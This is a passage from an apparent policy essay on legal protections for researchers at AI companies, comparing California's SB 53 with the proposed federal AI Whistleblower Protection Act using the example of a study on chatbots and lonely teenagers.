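Researchers also need protection if the company ignores their findings. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A user researcher who found that a chatbot was making lonely teenagers lonelier would probably not be protected, unless the company was also breaking another law.

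The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go further by covering employees who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It would help the researcher disclose a finding about lonely teenagers, but it wouldn't require the company to let her run the study she needs to get that finding.
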